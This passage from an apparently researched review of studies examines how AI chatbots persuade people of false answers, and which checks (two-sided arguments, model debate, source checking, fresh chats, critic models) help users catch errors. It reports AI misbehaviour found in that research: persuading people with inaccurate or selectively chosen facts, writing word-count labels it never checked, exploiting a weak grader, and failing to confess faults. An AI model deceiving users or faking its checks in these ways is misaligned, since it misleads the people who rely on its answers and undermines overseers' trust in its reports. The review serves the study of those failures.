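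That is more encouraging than what Jones and colleagues found without feedback. The money may have made people more attentive, and each person heard both good and bad advice, which could have made the bad advice easier to notice. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the people who noticed Claude was wrong were better informed, and so less likely to follow wrong advice anyway.

### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

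In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion about conspiracy theories, which people tend to care about more than quiz answers. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and the participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

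The table shows how many points belief moved, on average, towards the side the model was supposed to argue for.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
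| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the difference between promoting and debunking the theories was small enough to be due to chance. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude was better at promoting the theories and Gemini was better at debunking them, but on average the three models shifted belief by about 20 points in each direction. This fits the estimates by Jones and colleagues, who found almost no truth advantage among people who were unsure. Participants in these experiments started out unsure, at about 55 on the scale.

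People liked the misleading arguments better in the first two experiments. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, they rated the strength of the arguments for a theory at 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against. They also felt they had learned more from the arguments for a theory. The researchers suggest that participants may have preferred these arguments because they supported theories the participants had picked and already found partly credible.

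Telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its success at promoting theories by almost two-thirds, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the 14.8% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In these conversations, belief fell by an average of 14.4 points.

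The paper's figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much as the abandoned conversations. The effect fell by about 7.3 points, from 11.9 to 4.6. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of GPT-4o's earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Weaker arguments would therefore account for a little over 4 points of the drop, and the abandoned conversations for about 3.

Even with the instruction, the model could mislead people with facts. Someone who wants to suggest a cover-up can mention that officials met in private and that a document is missing, both of which may be true, and leave out the ordinary explanation. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, even the unrestricted model raised belief by 10.7 points. Checking each fact in a chatbot's argument may therefore not reveal that the conclusion is wrong.

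Other results did favour the truth. With the unrestricted model, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. The scale may explain some of this difference, since a person who starts at 55 can rise only 45 points but fall 55. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started, so the damage was reversible, at least in the short term.

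In the conversations where GPT-5.2 was supposed to argue for the theories, it did so only 21.4% of the time and more often argued against them, so these participants' belief fell by 14 points. This behavior seems to result from how OpenAI trained it, since the researchers had explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. The other three companies' models were similarly advanced and mostly complied.

True claims had the clearest advantage over false ones in what people were willing to post. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after arguments against it. It rose by about 9 points after arguments for it with both Claude and Grok, but neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful about a claim when others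 will see them make it, even if they privately find it convincing.

### Why the number of claims matters

If false arguments often persuade people at least as well as true ones, something other than truth must be persuading them. The main candidate is information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for political positions with 76,977 people in Britain (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025). They checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly using another model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

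The researchers told the models to use one of several strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or simply being as persuasive as possible. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but because there were only eight strategies to compare, the data are consistent with anything from 0.09 to 0.99.

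When told to provide information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. If the counts were 25 and 10, accurate claims about doubled, from 8 to nearly 16, while inaccurate ones more than quadrupled, from about 2 to nearly 10.

Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims than a source of persuasive power. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, and its persuasiveness didn't increase. This second test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

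This study compares accurate and inaccurate supporting claims. It doesn't directly compare true and false answers, because political opinions can't be marked true or false. The two comparisons differ because a chatbot can support a right answer with a made-up statistic or, as the conspiracy experiments show, a wrong answer with accurate facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest between AI and expert debaters. Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and AI that had to write at human speed and length made about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, both human and AI, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so padding an answer may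 persuade people less than adding checkable claims would.

Participants barely noticed inaccuracy. Their ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Nobody knows exactly why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, as the students in Petty and Cacioppo's study did when they had little at stake. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

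The debater experiments cast doubt on a rival explanation, that AI persuades by sounding certain. In the quiz experiments, Liu and colleagues found that words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for part of Claude's advantage over paid human persuaders. But in the debater experiments, the AI systems used fewer such words than the human persuaders did, and differences in wording didn't explain why the AI systems won.

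The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Jones and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after each conversation, so it isn't clear whether belief in a false answer about physics would fade as quickly as a change in political opinion.

Facts also seem better at changing opinions than at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign real petitions. Providing information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at raising support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. This may not matter much for ordinary wrong answers, since someone who believes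 a chatbot's figure needs no further motivation to copy it into a report.

Newer models may fill their messages with even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion instructions from the *Science* study with a more recent model and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the *Science* study. The newer model is the most obvious explanation for the increase, though the 2026 study wasn't designed to compare models.

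### From assigned falsehoods to honest mistakes

Nearly all these models had instructions to persuade. Jones and colleagues allowed theirs to give false information, and Liu and colleagues told Claude when to argue for the wrong answer. By contrast, a chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake has no instructions about which side to take, and the user may have no opinion for it to change.

Some of these differences should make honest mistakes less persuasive than assigned falsehoods. A chatbot assigned to persuade would make dozens of claims, while one answering a question may make only a few. It may also back down if the user objects, as chatbots often do in tests of sycophancy. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, models persuaded 71% of the people who disagreed with them when the models held their position, but only 8% when the models conceded.

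There is also a reason to expect honest mistakes to be more persuasive than deliberate falsehoods. When the models in those experiments argued for the truth, they were usually arguing for the answer they would have given if asked. Jones and colleagues point out that the truth advantage might therefore be an advantage for whatever answer a model would give anyway. In an honest mistake, that answer is wrong. The model would then not weaken its case by conceding the truth, and its argument might be more coherent than one for a position it could identify as false.

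The human advisers provide a small test of this idea, because they had answered the questions themselves before the researchers assigned them a side. In the last conversation, advisers arguing for a wrong answer persuaded 43% of people if they had originally chosen that answer and 26% if they had originally rejected it. The honestly mistaken advisers were therefore more persuasive, but the groups were small, and nobody has shown the same effect in language models.

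The finding most likely to generalize is that people don't notice inaccurate supporting claims. In the debater experiments, the researchers told the models to use information, not to lie, so many of the inaccuracies were probably closer to ordinary errors than to deliberate falsehoods. GPT-5 made such errors even when defending right answers. On a question comparing the smoothness of a billiard ball with that of the Earth shrunk to the same size, it repeatedly gave Mount Everest's scaled height as about 0.15 mm instead of 0.04 mm.

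The study by Steyvers and colleagues offers more direct evidence, because its models gave their own answers instead of being told to argue for false ones. Readers were slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the wrong answers were a little less convincing. But readers had only the text to go on and couldn't ask the model questions.

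## Which kinds of challenge help people catch a wrong answer

When a user asks a chatbot to justify an answer, the reply usually gives only reasons the answer is right. Such explanations may mislead people mainly because they leave out the arguments against the answer. If so, it would help to ask for those arguments too. But if the problem is that all the arguments come from one conversation, it would be better to check the answer in a new conversation, with a different model or against an outside source.

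### Hearing the case against an answer

Palod and colleagues compared five ways of presenting an AI's answers, testing each on a separate group of 25 high-school graduates. The questions came from a very hard entrance exam in maths, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against it.

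| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The false acceptance rate was lowest when people saw both sides. Rates calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall figures differ from those in the table by little more than a point. The table only partly supports the paper's description of traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative". Seeing a trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without raising their acceptance of wrong ones, so it helped them tell the two apart about as well as the two-sided arguments did. Even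 the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones.

The samples are also too small to support firm conclusions. Each rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven judgements. Even if all the judgements were independent, which those by the same person aren't, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

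The arguments against an answer sometimes had little substance. In the paper's example, the AI evaluated an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in the answer itself. A careful reader could count the lack of a specific error in the answer's favour, which may be why people who saw both sides also accepted more right answers.

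People's sense that they understood the AI's reasoning was unreliable. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them see how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the trace in 56.5% of cases. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

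Another experiment better fits the phrase "persuasive but not informative". In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people given richer AI advice followed more of the right advice than people given plainer advice (77.4% compared with 67.8%), but they rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% compared with 43.8%).

Naming an alternative answer doesn't seem to be enough to help people catch a wrong one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. They adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong, and seeing the two answers did not significantly improve their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

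### What happened when people also talked to the model

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two-sided arguments with more people. Each of the 192 participants got four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a GPT-3.5 model and knew that it was usually but not always right. The model's first guesses, which the researchers had recorded beforehand, were right on three of the four questions. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it.

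Overall, people who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the model's guess was wrong, those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. They found no matching loss of accuracy when the guess was right. If there was none, the whole 4-point gain came from the quarter of questions the model guessed wrong, where the gain would have been about 16 points.

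Participants overall were still less accurate than the model, with 71% of their answers right compared with 75% of its guesses. Someone who accepted every guess would have done better than the average participant, but would also have accepted all the wrong ones.

In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the model's guess had been wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave arguments for the right answer during the conversation. Questioning can therefore expose a mistake when the model contradicts itself, but the researchers point out that it would fail against a model whose mistakes were consistent.

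### Debate between two models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, as long as somebody had a reason to expose it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) is an influential early study in which two opposing debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Debate improved the judges' accuracy, and making the debaters more persuasive improved it further. But when a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

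Later experiments with people have mostly had similar results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o, in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The single adviser was again more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, and 74.7% of people who had started out wrong changed their minds. But when it argued for the wrong answer and nobody contradicted it, only 49.3% of people who had started out right kept their answer.

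Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue about little-known technologies. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The rise overstates the effect of debate because the debate group happened to start below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing on these two-option questions. If everyone in that group had ignored the debate and guessed, accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. The final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, are a fairer comparison, but with groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, that gap could also be due to chance.

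A more basic problem with using these results as advice to chatbot users is that the single adviser in such experiments argues for the wrong answer half the time. A real chatbot usually argues for the answer it rates most likely, and it is right much more than half the time. On comparable questions, people who accepted every answer from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time would do better than the judges in the COVID-19 experiment, who were right 70.1% of the time with debate. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test, with people as judges and a leading model as adviser, in which any such method had beaten an adviser that chose its own side.

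In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found no benefit from seeing two sides. They had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, with help from a fact-checking AI. One group saw two full analyses, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This group did no better than people without help when the AI's own verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. The researchers think the group may have ignored both analyses. The two sides never answered each other and people couldn't ask them questions, which may explain why the result differed from that of the COVID-19 study.

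### Checking a source

The same fact-checking experiments also provide the best evidence for a different kind of check. Jain and colleagues varied how much of the AI's work people saw: search results, quotations from web pages, and the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. They analysed 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was low and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

When people saw everything except the confidence score, they were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. But they did significantly worse than people working alone on the sentences that the AI had misjudged. When people saw only the quotations and search results, they were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly. On the sentences it had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people working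 alone, a difference too small to count as an improvement. This was the only display that improved people's accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

The software guaranteed only that the quotations came from the pages it cited. A chatbot that writes a citation from memory can't guarantee even that, as Schwartz discovered. In the small interview study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people gave broken links and disreputable sources among their reasons for losing confidence in ChatGPT's answers, so opening a link can be useful even when the page is missing.

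The benefit didn't last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the raters' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than they were alone.

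Research can also backfire when people start from the chatbot's answer. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 hard questions and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The freelancers became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, even when they could earn $15 for every correct answer. The researchers suggest that people counted any page that confirmed one of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. Since a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, they would have found plenty of such pages.

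Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a choice between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral, one suggestion was to look up the words *klaku* and *krixa*, which was sensible because one means to cry and the other to scream. But experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. Ten others, who did the research without AI help, also averaged 73%. Two of those ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had read GPT-4's answers, though in such a small group that may just reflect differences between individuals.

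The two sets of results are compatible if people are less likely to catch a wrong answer when they see a conclusion before the evidence. The raters who benefited from quotations never saw the AI's verdict, while the freelancers read an answer and an argument for it before they opened a browser. Although neither study tested this, it may help to look for a source before reading the chatbot's explanation, or at least to search for the question instead of the chatbot's claims.

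### Asking again in a new conversation

Starting a new conversation probably helps, because the earlier answer is no longer in the text the model has to continue. GPT-4 recognised most of its own false claims when researchers asked about them separately, and Gemma changed its answers more readily when it couldn't see them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites Tsui's related finding of a "self-correction blind spot", in which models often failed to correct an error in their own output but did correct the identical error when it was presented as someone else's.

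The more often a chatbot repeats its mistakes, the less reassuring a repeated answer is. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and, when asked again in a new conversation, repeats 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the two answers agree, the chance that they are right rises only from 80% to 86%. If they differ, the chance that the first answer was right falls to 33%. Disagreement is therefore a much stronger signal than agreement.

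When the answers do differ, the user can ask the model to compare them in a new session, as Kim and Khashabi recommend. Their experiment supports this for models, which did best when shown both answers side by side. It didn't include any people, who would still have to decide whether to believe the model's conclusion.

Starting a new chat also discards information. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), an AI reviewed 47 software design documents, either with the conversation that had produced them or with the document alone. It caught 94.8% of the cases where the document had left out a decision when it had the conversation, and 62.4% when it didn't. On 423 chances to find faults visible in the document itself, the two versions differed by only four. If the earlier text had kept the reviewer from noticing mistakes, the version without the conversation should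 have caught clearly more of these faults. A user who opens a new chat should therefore paste in the relevant facts, but not the chatbot's argument.

A single review in a new session may work as well as several. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) tested repeated reviews with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work containing planted errors. Extra rounds did not improve on the single review, and one version of the procedure did considerably worse. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so extra rounds could be more useful on ordinary mistakes.

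### A second model as critic

A different model might not share the mistake. The BCG researchers recommended checking with a different model but had not tested it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a test in which one model did a task, a reviewer accepted or rejected the result, and the first model revised whatever the reviewer rejected.

When the model reviewed its own work, it caught more errors than any other reviewer, but only because it rejected so many answers. It rejected 35% of the answers that were already right and made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair. A reviewer from another family of models caught fewer errors but made only 2.3 rejections per repair, and it was the only reviewer that produced a significant gain in accuracy. Self-review would have done more damage if the first model had changed its answer after every mistaken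 rejection. It kept its right answer in 15 of the 18 cases and switched to a wrong one in the other three.

Variety also seemed to help in a study by Carro and colleagues, in which groups of three AI judges discussed a debate before deciding. When all three were copies of one model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In mixed groups the figures were roughly reversed, at 18.7% and 25.8%. The mixed judges also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not come entirely from the different models. A second model can also be a poor judge. Access to a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

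Two models can make the same mistake, and then a second opinion does harm. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from AI systems. Wrong AI advice led teams to abandon a right answer in 1.7% of cases overall, but in more than 10% when two systems gave the same wrong answer. When one system agreed with a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to accept correct advice 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall.

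Using a critic to help people is also harder than building a good one. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find flaws in answers, found them better than individual people did. But according to Jain and colleagues, people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Rewarding a model for admitting its faults

All these methods leave the chatbot's training unchanged. OpenAI has experimented with training a model to answer one kind of question honestly, whatever it wrote before. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report, or confession, when prompted by a system message. In the report, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything uncertain.

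A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted, and then said in its confession that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. The labels resemble o3's invented checks on a smaller scale, and a confession might expose this kind of false reassurance.

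On tests that tried to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That average includes cases where the model did nothing wrong, so it understates how often the model hid a fault when it had committed one. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the research, gives more detailed figures for five tests of made-up facts.

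| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Made nothing up | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to only about 95%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model failed to confess in about 7% of the answers that contained something made up, and it confessed to a nonexistent fault in about 21% of the others. A user who saw a confession could be about 78% sure that the answer contained something false, at least on questions this difficult. That is a far better signal than most replies to "are you sure?", but nobody has tested how the confessions affect what ordinary users believe.

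The model had no list of correct answers to learn from during this training. According to OpenAI, the training still worked because a truthful report is usually easier to write than a false one that would get past the reward model. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

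OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says almost all the missed faults came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model failed to detect its mistake. Confessions should therefore work best when a model has taken a shortcut or claimed a check it never ran. They help much less with an ordinary factual error, where nothing in the model's output conflicts with the wrong answer, so the model has no fault to report.
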